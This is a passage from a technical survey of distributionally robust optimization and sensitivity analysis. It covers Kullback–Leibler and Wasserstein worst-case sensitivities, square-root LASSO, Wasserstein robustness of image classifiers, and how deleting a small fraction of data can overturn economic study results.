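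Some of the formulas also depend on the number of data points. If the losses come from a normal distribution with variance 1, the Kullback–Leibler sensitivity settles at about 1.41 in large samples. The total-variation sensitivity, which is half the range of the losses, averages about 2.5 with 100 points and 3.9 with 10,000, and it keeps growing. Larger samples also shrink the interval of ε on which the total-variation formula is exact. With n equally weighted points, the smallest loss has probability 1/n, and the adversary has moved all of it when ε reaches 2/n. After that, the adversary must take probability from points with larger losses, so further increases in ε raise the expected loss more slowly. The formula for the cap is likewise exact only up to ε = 1/(n − 1).

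### Mean loss against spread

All of the sensitivities in the table measure how spread out the losses are. If every point has the same loss, reweighting the data cannot raise the expected loss, so the sensitivity is zero. Adding a constant to every loss leaves the sensitivity unchanged, and doubling every loss doubles it. Gotoh, Kim and Lim prove that worst-case sensitivity has these properties for a broad class of uncertainty sets, so it is what risk theorists call a generalized measure of deviation. Their proof also shows that the growth rate is g(ε) = ε^(1/k) if the divergence of a small reweighting grows as the k-th power of its size. Smooth φ-divergences have k = 2, and the other sets in the table have k = 1.

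Distributionally robust optimization chooses parameters to minimize the largest expected loss over an uncertainty set. The model does not get to refit after the adversary has moved. For a small set, this amounts to minimizing

mean loss + g(ε) × worst-case sensitivity.

Model A has the lower mean, 4 against 4.4 for model B, but it is much more sensitive. To first order, their worst cases under a Kullback–Leibler radius ε are equal when

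4 + 4.47√ε = 4.4 + 0.69√ε,

which gives ε ≈ 0.011. The exact crossing is at about 0.0106. For any larger radius, model B has the better worst case. A shift of this size is modest, since the adversary raises the probability of model A's largest loss from 20% to about 26%.

With a smooth φ-divergence, the approximation penalizes the standard deviation of the losses. Gotoh and colleagues, in the May 2026 revision of their work on robustness measures, credit John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong with showing that this kind of robust optimization is almost the same as variance regularization, which adds a penalty on the variance to the average loss. In another version of the problem, there is no fixed limit on how far the adversary's distribution Q can depart from P, but the adversary incurs a penalty of D(Q, P)/δ. The expected loss under the adversary's choice then rises by about δVar/φ″(1), which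 is linear in δ and depends on the variance rather than the standard deviation.

For the Kullback–Leibler and modified χ² divergences, the gradient of m + √(2εVar) with respect to the parameters is Σ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where the qᵢ are the worst-case probabilities derived above. Each training step therefore gives extra weight to points with large losses. If ε is too large, the formula for qᵢ can become negative at points with small losses, and minimizing the penalized loss would then increase those losses, whereas the true worst-case expected loss never falls when the loss at a data point rises.

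Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, derive how the solution itself moves in the version with a price. In terms of a loss, the parameters change by about

−(δ/φ″(1)) H⁻¹ Cov(∇ℓ, ℓ),

where Cov is the covariance over the data. This is the retraining formula −H⁻¹g_Q with Q equal to the worst-case reweighting. Suppose that 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are now data values and the model estimates their mean with the loss ½(θ − x)². The covariance is then −κ₃/2 = −18, so the estimate moves from 4 toward the outlier by 18δ. Huber's estimator would move away from it, because robust statistics guards against bad values, whereas distributionally robust optimization treats an extreme value as a sign of outcomes that may become more common.

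A robust solution does not necessarily do better than the ordinary one on new data from the original population. "SAA" in the 2021 title stands for sample average approximation, which is ordinary minimization of the average loss. The paper also considers negative δ, which reweights the data in the decision-maker's favor. On a finite dataset, either a slightly pessimistic solution (positive δ) or a slightly optimistic one (negative δ) generally outperforms the ordinary solution, but which one depends on the problem. The best achievable gain is only of order 1/n², because moving away from the ordinary solution worsens performance by an amount proportional to δ², while its effect on sampling error is proportional to δ/n. Optimistic solutions are also always more sensitive to errors in the probabilities than the ordinary solution, so someone who tunes δ only for average performance may get a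 more fragile model.

### Robust to one set, fragile to another

Models A and C have the same mean loss of 4. A Kullback–Leibler adversary raises the expected loss of A more, because A has one very large loss, whereas an adversary with capped ratios raises that of C more, because one very small loss pulls down C's mean. Robust optimization can therefore select either model, depending on the uncertainty set.

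Gotoh and colleagues found the same conflict in an inventory problem. A shop buys items for 2 and sells them for 10. It loses 4 for each unit of demand it cannot meet, and unsold items are worthless. They simulated 100 demands, drawing each from an exponential distribution whose mean was 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise. The average cost is lowest when the shop orders 24 items. The shop then usually makes a profit, but a rare surge in demand is very costly.

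With a modified χ² set of radius 1.7, the robust order rises to 44, which limits the damage from a surge. With a cap on the ratios at ε = 0.45, the order falls to 18. The cap's sensitivity is the gap between the mean cost and the lowest cost. A smaller order narrows this gap by limiting how much the shop can earn on a good day, but it also makes surges more expensive. This "robust" order is therefore more fragile than the ordinary one when measured by the χ² sensitivity. Gotoh and colleagues recommend first looking at the distribution of costs under the ordinary solution, and then choosing a set whose sensitivity depends on the part of the distribution that causes concern. In this example, that part is the tail of high costs, which the cap does not protect against.

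They choose the size of the set by plotting mean cost against sensitivity for a range of ε. At a χ² radius of 0.114, the sensitivity falls from 211 to 190, or by about 10% (the paper prints 7.7%), while the expected profit falls from 13.2 to 10.3, or by 22%. If that loss of profit is too large, it may be better to change the problem, for example by adding an option to return unsold items for 0.75 each, which pays out when the shop has ordered too much. The option lowers the sensitivity from 186 to 178 at an order of 44, without changing the expected profit of 3.3, if its price equals its expected payout, though a real supplier would probably charge more.

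The conflict is sometimes milder. Gotoh and colleagues also chose portfolios from 30 industry indices, using 1,082 months of returns, to minimize the average of the worst 10% of losses. Either set reduced both sensitivities, though the total-variation set gave the best trade-off when they measured sensitivity by total variation, and the capped set did when they measured it by the cap. An average over the worst outcomes can itself be very sensitive to reweighting. For model A, the worst half of the losses average 6.2. Moving ε/2 of the probability to the largest loss, 10, pushes an equal probability at a loss of 3 out of the worst half, so this average rises by (ε/2)(10 − 3)/0.5 = 7ε, compared with 4.5ε for the ordinary mean.

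In a Bayesian model, the probabilities of the data depend on unknown parameters, so an adversary could change two distributions, the likelihood of the data given the parameters and the posterior over the parameters. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) defines a separate sensitivity for each. Likelihood sensitivity comes from the variance of the loss for given parameters, and posterior sensitivity comes from errors in the posterior. An analyst can use a different divergence for each distribution.

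### How small a shift does the damage?

Choosing ε is difficult because few people know whether a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01 is realistic for their data. It is often easier to name an unacceptable loss and ask how small a shift could cause it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system at a threshold y as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that raises the expected loss to y. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also describes such measures as easier to interpret than a worst case over a set of preset size.

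For thresholds close to the mean, inverting the square-root formula gives

I(y) ≈ (y − m)²/(2Var).

The exact value takes only a one-dimensional search:

I(y) = max over λ of {λy − log E_P[exp(λℓ)]}.

For model A and a threshold of 5, the approximation gives 0.05 and the exact stability is 0.045. The adversary only has to raise the probability of the largest loss from 20% to 32%. Model B reaches an expected loss of 5 only if all the points with a loss of 4 disappear, which requires a divergence of log 2.5 ≈ 0.92, about 20 times as much. At a threshold of 4.45, model B is the less stable of the two because its expected loss is already close to that level. A divergence of 0.005 is enough to reach it, compared with 0.010 for model A.

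Namkoong and colleagues show that stability is hard to estimate when the threshold is high, because it then depends on large losses that rarely appear in the data. For losses with tails like those of a gamma distribution, the best possible estimator has an error of order n^(−a), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of observations. For the gamma distribution itself, a is the smaller of ½ and the ratio of the mean loss to the threshold. If the threshold is at most twice the mean loss, halving the error takes four times as much data, as in most statistical problems. If the threshold is four times the mean, it takes 16 times as much.

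Namkoong and colleagues motivate the measure with two classifiers that predict whether people use healthcare. The two had nearly the same accuracy on data from 2015, but their performance diverged widely in later years. Reweighting individual errors could not have predicted this, because when every loss is 0 or 1, the variance depends only on the error rate, so two classifiers with the same error rate also have the same worst case. They therefore allow the loss to be the average error among people with the same values of some variables, such as age or income, and the adversary can change only how common those values are. In their experiments, the designs with the highest measured stability kept performing well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

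Averaging within groups usually makes a model look less fragile. Suppose model A's losses of 1 and 10 belong to one group and its losses of 2, 3 and 4 to another. The group averages are 5.5 and 3, with a variance of 1.5. If only the sizes of the groups can change, the Kullback–Leibler sensitivity falls from 4.47 to 1.73, and the expected loss cannot exceed 5.5.

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) ask the same question about statistical conclusions. They look for the smallest shift that brings a parameter, such as a treatment effect, to zero, so that its sign could change. If that shift has divergence D, the s-value is exp(−D). It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. For the expected loss minus 5, the s-value is 0.96 for model A and 0.4 for model B. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, based on their experience,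 but say the threshold should depend on how much the data are likely to shift. A value of 0.6 corresponds to a divergence of 0.51, much larger than the shifts for which the square-root formula is accurate.

They illustrate the s-value with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have almost the same regression line, with a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002. In the second dataset, the points follow a curve that rises and then falls. Its s-value is 0.63, because giving more weight to the falling part flattens the line. The fourth dataset has an s-value of 0, the most stable possible, but all but one of its points share the same x, so the slope depends entirely on the remaining point. Reweighting can't bring the slope to zero as long as that point keeps some weight. However, deleting the point makes the slope impossible to estimate, and correcting an error in its y-value could change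 the slope to anything. A low s-value therefore does not protect against errors in individual data points.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends these measures to such errors. Its adversary can both reweight data points and alter them, with a separate penalty for each. The criterion reduces to the earlier measures when the penalty for altering points is infinite. With a finite penalty, the most damaging shift generally combines reweighting and alteration.

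## Worst-case sensitivity when data points are moved

Reweighting a sample cannot produce values that the sample lacks. New data usually contain such values, and measurement errors change existing values. To cover these changes, the uncertainty set must limit how far data points move instead of how much their probabilities change.

### The cost of moving probability

Turning a distribution P into another distribution Q requires a transport plan, which specifies how much probability travels from each place to each other place. Let z be the starting position of a randomly chosen bit of probability and z′ its final position. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan:

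d_p(P, Q) = min over plans of (E‖z − z′‖^p)^(1/p).

For p = 2 this is the root mean square distance travelled.

Suppose P gives equal probability to the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Raising every value by 0.01 produces a distribution at a Wasserstein distance d₂ of 0.01 from P, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P is infinite because none of the original values remains. If 0.05 of the probability is instead shifted from 1 to 10, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.0126, but d₂ is about 1.4 because the probability is moved a long way.

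Bartl and colleagues object that uncertainty sets built only from reweightings of the observed points give meaningful results only with extra structural assumptions, which the data often cannot justify. A Wasserstein ball needs no such assumptions. As a sample grows, its empirical distribution also approaches the population distribution in Wasserstein distance, so a ball around the empirical distribution can serve as a confidence region for the population distribution.

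### The derivative of the robust optimal value

Suppose an analyst chooses θ and an adversary then moves the data by a distance of at most δ. The smallest worst-case loss the analyst can achieve is the robust optimal value

R(δ) = min over θ of max {L(θ, Q) : d_p(P, Q) ≤ δ}.

At δ = 0 it equals the ordinary optimal value V(P). For p > 1, Bartl and colleagues proved that its initial slope is

R′(0) = min over θ* of (E_P‖∇_z ℓ(z, θ*)‖^q)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

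where θ* ranges over the ordinary solutions, the parameters that minimize L(θ, P). The gradient ∇_z ℓ describes how the loss changes as the data point moves, with the parameters held fixed. For p = 2, q is also 2 and the slope is the root mean square length of this gradient. No Hessian appears in the formula.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- P has a finite p-th moment and puts no probability on the boundary of the space of possible data.
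- The gradient ∇_z ℓ is continuous in z and θ, and for parameters in any bounded set it grows no faster than |z|^(p−1).
- Robust solutions exist for small δ, and any sequence of them with δ going to 0 has a subsequence that converges to an ordinary solution.

The convergence assumption holds if the parameters lie in a closed, bounded set, or if the expected loss goes to infinity as the parameters do, provided the loss is continuous and grows no faster than |z|^p.

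The proof bounds the slope from both sides. For the upper bound, the analyst keeps an ordinary solution θ* while the adversary moves each point z by Δ. To first order, the loss at z changes by the inner product of ∇_z ℓ and Δ. Hölder's inequality limits the average change:

E[∇_z ℓ′ Δ] ≤ (E‖∇_z ℓ‖^q)^(1/q) (E‖Δ‖^p)^(1/p) ≤ δ (E‖∇_z ℓ‖^q)^(1/q).

The growth assumption keeps the gradients along the way from z to z + Δ close, on average, to the gradient at z.

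For the lower bound, the adversary moves each point in the direction that raises its loss fastest, by a distance proportional to ‖∇_z ℓ‖^(q−1), which makes Hölder's inequality an equality. Even if the analyst has switched to a robust solution θ_δ, its expected loss on the original data is at least V(P), so R increases by at least as much as the moves raise the expected loss at θ_δ. As δ shrinks, θ_δ approaches an ordinary solution, and the two bounds meet.

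With p = 2, a point moves twice as far if the loss there is twice as steep. These moves are optimal only to first order. The exact worst-case distribution usually has no formula, unlike the Kullback–Leibler adversary's, which is an exponential reweighting of the original distribution.

### Stretching the data or planting an outlier

Let P have mean m and standard deviation σ, and let the loss again be ½(θ − x)². Its gradient with respect to x is x − θ. At the fitted value θ = m, the root mean square of this gradient is σ, so the theorem gives a slope of σ for p = 2.

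The exact worst case confirms this. Moves with a root mean square of δ can raise the root mean square of x − θ by at most δ, so the largest expected loss at the fitted mean is ½(σ + δ)². The adversary reaches it by multiplying every deviation from the mean by 1 + δ/σ. Any other θ starts with a larger root mean square error and ends with a larger worst-case loss. Therefore

R(δ) = ½(σ + δ)²,

whose derivative at 0 is σ. If σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the robust optimal value is 0.605 and the linear formula gives 0.6.

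The effect of mixing in a distant point has no such limit. With σ = 1 and m = 0, the influence function of the optimal value, ½(x² − 1), rises from 4 at x = 3 to about 45,000 at x = 300. A Wasserstein adversary may also move data to 300, but the distance counts against the budget. Moving a fraction ε of the probability from the mean to a distance y uses δ = y√ε of the budget and raises the expected loss by ½εy² = ½δ², however large y is. At δ = 0.1 this raises the loss by 0.005, whereas stretching the whole distribution raises it by 0.105.

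The growth assumption keeps the loss from growing faster than the squared distance moved. If the loss grew like |x|³, the same move would raise the expected loss by about εy³ = δ²y. The adversary could make this increase arbitrarily large by increasing y, so the worst case would be infinite for every positive δ.

For p = 1, distant moves are cheap enough to break the formula even on a bounded space. Bartl and colleagues give the example of the loss x² on the interval from −1 to 1, with all of P at 0. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the formula would predict no sensitivity. But moving a fraction δ from 0 to 1 uses a budget of δ and raises the expected loss by δ, so the true slope is 1. For this distance, Gotoh and colleagues show that the sensitivity is the steepest slope of the loss from any data point to any other possible point:

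max over i and z of [ℓ(z) − ℓ(zᵢ)] / ‖z − zᵢ‖.

Robust optimization can be pointless when the steepest slope of the loss is the same across decisions. In an inventory problem where items sell for 10, the steepest slope is 10 because each lost unit of demand can mean one fewer sale. This slope is the same for every order quantity between the smallest and largest observed demand, so the robust solution stays at the ordinary one for a wide range of radii.

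Analysts can also require the adversary's moves to preserve the mean of the data. For one-dimensional data and p = 2, Bartl and colleagues find that the sensitivity is then the standard deviation of the gradient instead of its root mean square. They apply this to a call option, which pays the amount by which a share price exceeds a fixed level. The payoff has slope 1 if the option pays and 0 otherwise. In their example, the share price is 1 and the option pays with a probability of about 16%, so the constraint lowers the sensitivity from 0.39 to 0.36.

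### How the solution moves

Choosing parameters other than θ* in anticipation of the adversary brings the analyst no first-order gain, because the upper bound in the proof applies to an analyst who keeps θ* and equals the slope of R. Bartl and colleagues describe the result as an instance of the envelope theorem.

If several solutions have the same ordinary expected loss, the analyst should keep the least sensitive one. For example, if a regression dataset contains two identical copies of an input variable, the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) make the same predictions on the original data, but an adversary can alter the two copies separately. With the loss ½(y − θ′x)², the gradient with respect to x is −(y − θ′x)θ, so the sensitivity is proportional to the length of θ, which is 1 for (1, 0) and about 0.71 for (½, ½).

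To see how far the parameters should move, let S(θ) = (E_P‖∇_z ℓ(z, θ)‖^q)^(1/q). For small δ, the robust problem is approximately to minimize

L(θ, P) + δS(θ).

Near θ*, moving the parameters by u raises the expected loss by about ½u′Hu and changes the second term by δ∇S′u. The best move is therefore u = −δH⁻¹∇S, which saves ½δ²∇S′H⁻¹∇S. A second theorem by Bartl and colleagues makes this precise:

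dθ/dδ = −H⁻¹∇S(θ*) at δ = 0.

For p = 2, ∇S is the average of [∇∇_z ℓ]∇_z ℓ divided by S, where ∇∇_z ℓ is the matrix of mixed derivatives in the parameters and the data. The theorem requires a twice continuously differentiable loss, a solution θ* away from the edge of the allowed parameters, and robust solutions that converge to θ*. The mixed derivatives must grow slightly more slowly than |z|^(p−1), and they must vanish wherever ∇_z ℓ does, except on a set of probability zero. The Hessian H must also be invertible, as in the retraining formula. The theorem for R does not require an invertible Hessian, so the robust optimal value can have a slope even when the solution has no finite rate of change.

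To first order, retraining on the adversary's data gives the robust solution. Moving a point from z to z + Δ changes the fitted parameters at the rate IF(z + Δ) − IF(z), and averaging this difference over the worst-case moves gives the robust solution's derivative.

For the mean, S(θ) = √(σ² + (θ − m)²), which has slope zero at θ = m, so the estimate does not change. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, it stays at 4 because the adversary moves the large values up and the small values down, and the two effects cancel. An adversary who reweights the data instead pulls the estimate toward 10.

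### Square-root LASSO

In regression the estimate does move. Take the squared error (y − θ′x)², and let the adversary alter the inputs but not the outcomes y. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy showed in 2019 that for p = 2 the robust problem is then equivalent to minimizing

√(E_P[(y − θ′x)²]) + δ‖θ‖.

The norm of θ depends on how the analyst measures the size of a change in x. If the size is the largest change in any single input, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the method is square-root LASSO, which statisticians use to shrink coefficients and set some of them to zero.

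There is generally no formula for the exact solution. Bartl and colleagues derive the approximation

θ_δ ≈ θ* − δ√V(P) D⁻¹ sign(θ*),

where D = E_P[xx′]. If the inputs are uncorrelated, every coefficient moves toward zero, and those on inputs with little variance move furthest. The proof for square-root LASSO requires that no coefficient of θ* is exactly zero, because the sign function jumps there.

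They compared the approximation with exact solutions on 2,000 simulated observations. The ten independent inputs and the noise each had variance 1, and the true coefficients ranged in size from 0.2 to 3. The approximate and exact coefficients agreed closely. In the idealized population version of this example, the formula moves every coefficient toward zero by δ, while the exact movement is δ/√(1 − 10δ²) until a coefficient reaches zero. At δ = 0.1 the exact movement is 0.105. The smallest coefficient reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.17 and stays there, but the linear formula has it reach zero at δ = 0.2 and then change sign.

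### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are images altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, in a way that makes a neural network misclassify them. Bartl and colleagues proposed measuring a network's robustness to these images by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the data, but did not compute this measure for any network.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, carried out the computation for networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers designed to withstand attacks. They used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. In one version, they measured the size of a change by the largest change in any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the length of a gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

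If p is infinite, every image has the same limit δ. The sensitivity is the average length of the gradient, and the worst first-order move changes each pixel value by δ in the direction that raises the loss. This well-known attack is called the fast gradient sign method. If p = 2, only the root mean square change across images is limited, so the adversary can make small changes to images that are easy to get misclassified and larger changes to harder ones.

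With a limit of 8/255, the networks classified an average of 57.7% of images correctly under a standard attack on individual images, and 45.5% under the p = 2 attack. The strength of the p = 2 attack depended heavily on the loss. It left accuracy at 61.3% with the usual cross-entropy loss and at 79.0% with another common loss. With both losses, the attack uses part of its budget on images that the network already misclassifies, so Bai and colleagues designed a loss that is zero for those images.

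The theorem does not apply directly to accuracy, because an error rate changes only when an image crosses a boundary between classes and its gradient is zero everywhere else. But images near a boundary need to move only a little to cross it. If the distances of correctly classified images from the boundary have density f near zero, changing the class of all images within a distance t uses a budget of δ = √(ft³/3) and raises the error rate by ft. The increase in error is therefore proportional to δ^(2/3), and its slope is infinite at δ = 0. If f = 0.4, a budget of 0.01 adds about 3.6 percentage points of error.

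Bai and colleagues converted the sensitivity of the loss into an approximate lower bound on accuracy. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 on correctly classified images and 3 on misclassified ones. An attack that raises the expected loss by 0.25 can then reduce accuracy by at most about 0.25/2.5 = 10 percentage points. This reasoning fails when many images lie near a boundary, where a tiny increase in loss can change the class, so Bai and colleagues assume that the classes are well separated. For 100 images and one common architecture, computing this lower bound and a corresponding upper bound took about half a second, compared with 401 seconds for the standard attack. The bounds worked well for small δ, but at δ = 8/255 some networks' accuracy under attack fell below the computed lower bound.

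Sampling theory is little help in choosing δ for images. Bai and colleagues cite a bound on the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample and its population that shrinks like n^(−1/k), where n is the sample size and k is the number of coordinates. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so halving this bound requires 2³⁰⁷² times as many images.

Bai, He and colleagues used the sensitivity in training in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). With p = 2, all the images share one budget, so an exact attack would need to consider the whole dataset at every step. Instead, they gave each batch of images a budget proportional to its sensitivity, and estimated the overall sensitivity from 10% of the training images. They then trained five RobustBench networks for up to 20 more passes through the original training images.

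Accuracy under the p = 2 attack rose for all five networks, by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points. Accuracy under attacks with the same limit for every image rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks previously trained only on the original data, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three, which had been trained on much larger datasets. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points for all five. The tests used the same type of attack as the training, so the gains might be smaller against a different one.

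### Second-order terms

The linear formula for the mean omits the term ½δ², which is small compared with σδ only if δ is much smaller than 2σ. If σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.001 in the expected loss, but the actual rise is 0.006. More generally, the gradient of a squared error with respect to the data is proportional to the residual, so a regression model that fits its data almost perfectly has a first-order sensitivity near zero, even if moderate changes to the inputs would cause large errors.

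Bartl and colleagues gave an upper bound on the second-order term for p > 2, using the largest curvature of the loss at each data point. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derived the exact term. For a fixed θ, the worst-case expected loss is

L(θ, P) + δS(θ) + ½δ² E_P[T′(∇_z²ℓ)T] + smaller terms,

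where δT is the adversary's first-order move and ∇_z²ℓ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the data. The curvature therefore matters only in the direction in which each point already moves. In the mean example T = (x − m)/σ and the second derivative is 1, so the new term is ½δ² and the expansion is exact.

If the analyst also re-optimizes θ, the worst-case loss falls by ½δ²∇S′H⁻¹∇S to second order. In a regression with one input of variance 1, noise of variance s² and loss ½(y − θx)², this reduces the second-order term from ½δ²θ*² to ½δ²(θ*² − s²). The term is negative when s > |θ*|, and the linear formula then overestimates the robust optimal value.

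Sauldubois's proof requires that no single data value have positive probability, which rules out the empirical distribution of a dataset. It also requires the loss to be strongly concave in the data, with a gradient bounded away from zero. Squared error violates both requirements on the loss, yet the expansion is exact for it, so those requirements are not necessary.

The result also covers objectives that are not simple averages over the data. In a numerical example of this kind, the linear approximation differed significantly from the true worst case once the radius exceeded 0.25, while the second-order approximation remained good. Sauldubois initialized neural networks that search for the worst-case distribution with the second-order solution, which took much less time than random initialization.

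Regret is the gap between a model's expected loss and the smallest loss achievable on the same distribution. Sauldubois cites a result by Fiechtner and Blanchet that the first-order sensitivity of regret is zero at the ordinary solution, so the second-order term is the leading one. For the mean, regret is half the squared distance between the old mean and the new one. The worst move for p = 2 shifts every point by δ in the same direction and causes a regret of ½δ². Stretching the data around their mean raises the expected loss fastest but causes no regret, because the old estimate is still the best one.

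## Removing the most influential small fraction of the data

Losing a random 1% of a dataset rarely matters, but an adversary who chooses which 1% to delete can do far more damage, even without adding false values. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) defines the maximum influence perturbation as the largest possible change in a quantity of interest φ from deleting at most a fraction α of the n data points and refitting the model. The deleted points that cause this change are the most influential set.

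Broderick and colleagues were thinking of economic policy, where surveys miss people for non-random reasons and governments apply a study's conclusions to people who did not take part in it. If a few households determine a conclusion, it may not hold in a population that differs only slightly from the sample.

Finding the exact answer by brute force means refitting the model for every possible subset. There are about a billion ways to delete four of 400 points, so at one second per fit the search would take 33 years. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that trying every set of 16 households in a trial of 16,500 would take over 10⁴⁶ years. They also cite a proof by Moitra and Rohatgi that, even for least-squares regression with p coefficients and even with cleverer algorithms, the time for an exact search grows like n, the number of data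 points, raised to a power proportional to p.

### Adding up influence scores

Broderick and colleagues approximate the answer with the infinitesimal jackknife, in which deleting a point lowers its weight from 1 to 0. The method has five steps:

1. Fit the model to all n points.
2. For each point i, compute ψᵢ, the derivative of φ with respect to the point's weight. Deleting the point changes φ by about −ψᵢ.
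3. Sort the values −ψᵢ from largest to smallest.
4. Add up the first αn of them, leaving out any that are negative. The total is the approximate maximum influence perturbation.
5. Delete the chosen points, refit the model and measure the actual change in φ.

The last step requires one more fit and gives a guaranteed lower bound on the maximum change, because the maximum is at least as large as the change from removing any particular set. To find the smallest set whose removal causes a given change, the analyst instead keeps adding points until the total is large enough. Broderick and colleagues extend Giordano and colleagues' error bound to this search, but they do not expect its constants to be useful in practice.

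The quantity φ can be a regression coefficient, one end of a confidence interval, or the expected loss on a target T. For the expected loss, the retraining formula gives −ψᵢ = (1/n) g_T′H⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at point i. If the αn largest scores are all positive, the predicted rise in loss is

α × (average of g_T′H⁻¹gᵢ over the αn points where it is largest).

The average in brackets is a tail average, the conditional value-at-risk of the scores.

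Suppose a model estimates the mean of 1,000 values that follow a standard normal distribution, and the target has mean 1 and variance 1. The score of a value x is then x. The largest 1% of the values average about 2.67, so the predicted rise in loss from deleting these ten values is 0.0267. Refitting without them moves the mean to −0.027 and raises the loss by 0.0273. Deleting ten values at random typically moves the mean by only 0.003.

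### Signal, noise and shape

Broderick and colleagues explain fragility with three quantities. The signal Δ is the change in φ that would overturn the conclusion. The noise σ is the root mean square of nψᵢ, which is the influence function evaluated at the data points, so σ/√n is the usual standard error. The shape is the sum in step 4 divided by σ, and it depends on α and on the tail of the scores. The approximation therefore predicts that deleting a fraction α can overturn the conclusion when

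Δ/σ ≤ shape.

For α = 1% and normally distributed scores, the shape is 0.0266. It cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)), or about 0.0995, which it reaches when all the deleted points have the same score. Heavy tails make the shape smaller for a given σ, because a few very large scores then account for most of the noise. Outliers still tend to make a conclusion more fragile, because they increase σ.

The largest change, σ times the shape, does not shrink as the sample grows, whereas the standard error shrinks like 1/√n. With normal scores, deleting the most influential 1% of the data moves an estimate by more than half the width of its 95% confidence interval once n exceeds about 5,400. Deleting 1% of the data can reverse the estimate's sign unless the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is larger than 0.0266√n in absolute value. This threshold is 2.7 for 10,000 points and 27 for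 a million. In a large enough sample, deleting any fixed fraction can make a non-significant result significant.

A regression result can be fragile even when the model is correct. Broderick and colleagues simulated regressions with 5,000 data points, normal errors and the correct model. Deleting less than 1% of the points could flip the sign of the slope when the errors were large relative to the spread of the input. But a least-squares result can also be robust to deleting a small fraction of the data, even though the influence function of least squares is unbounded, because deletion cannot move a point to an extreme value.

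### Economic studies re-examined

In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, public health insurance for low-income people. A survey of 23,741 people a year later found improvements on all seven measures of self-reported health, most with p-values well below 0.01. Broderick and colleagues found that deleting about 0.3% to 1.2% of the respondents reversed the sign of each effect.

They also re-examined Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households. The original study found that consumption rose in these households and among their non-poor neighbours. A third re-analysis covered seven randomized trials of microcredit, or small loans, in different countries, none of which had found a significant effect on business profits. The table gives some of the results, with standard errors in brackets.

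| Study and outcome | Sample size | Original estimate | Points deleted | Refitted estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, days without limits from poor health | about 22,000 | 1.32 (0.56) | 10 | 1.08 (0.56) | no longer significant |
| Medicaid, same outcome | about 22,000 | 1.32 (0.56) | 73 | −0.02 (0.54) | sign |
| Cash transfers, poor households | about 10,500 | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 | −2.6 (3.5) | sign |
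| Cash transfers, non-poor households | about 4,300 | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 | 16.3 (8.9) | no longer significant |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households | about 4,300 | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 | −0.6 (6.8) | sign |
| Microcredit in Mexico, profit | 16,561 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 0.4 (3.2) | sign |
| Microcredit in Mexico, profit | 16,561 | −4.5 (5.9) | 15 | 7.0 (2.5) | significant, opposite sign |
| Microcredit in Mongolia, profit | 961 | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 | 0.02 (0.18) | sign |

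The effect on poor households was the most robust of these, since reversing it required removing 6.6% of the sample. The Mexico trial was the largest of the seven microcredit trials and the most fragile.

Refitting mostly confirmed the predictions. Broderick and colleagues looked for 96 changes of sign or significance in their regressions. Of these, 89 occurred, and the seven that did not all involved significance. The approximation did much worse in a Bayesian model that combined the seven microcredit trials, when φ was the logarithm of a parameter for how much the effect varied between countries. It predicted that deleting 177 points, or 0.5% of the data, would lower φ from −3.10 to −4.97, but refitting raised it to −1.60. The parameter cannot be negative and was already close to zero, where its response to the weights was strongly nonlinear.

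*Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) reports the same kind of fragility in a comparison of gene activity in intestinal cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. Deleting less than 1% of the cells could change the results for thousands of genes, and deleting a single cell was enough for hundreds of them. Biologists usually summarize such results as a list of the gene groups that differ most, and deleting 1% to 2% of the cells could replace at least half of the top ten groups.

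### Outliers that mask one another

Refitting without the chosen points can prove that a conclusion is fragile but not that it is robust, because the method may have chosen the wrong points. Huang and colleagues looked for such failures in least-squares regression. In one simulation, 1,000 points lay near x = 0 around a line with slope −1, and ten more lay near x = 25, well above that line. The slope for all the data was 0.59 (the main text gives 0.52), and without the ten outliers it was −0.99. The approximation chose eight of the outliers and two ordinary points as the ten whose removal would lower the slope most. It predicted a slope of 0.46 without them, and refitting gave 0.28, so an analyst would have wrongly concluded that removing ten points could not change the sign.

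A simpler example explains the miss. Put 100 points on the line y = −x, half at x = 1 and half at x = −1, and add ten outliers at x = 10, y = 10. The least-squares line through the origin has slope

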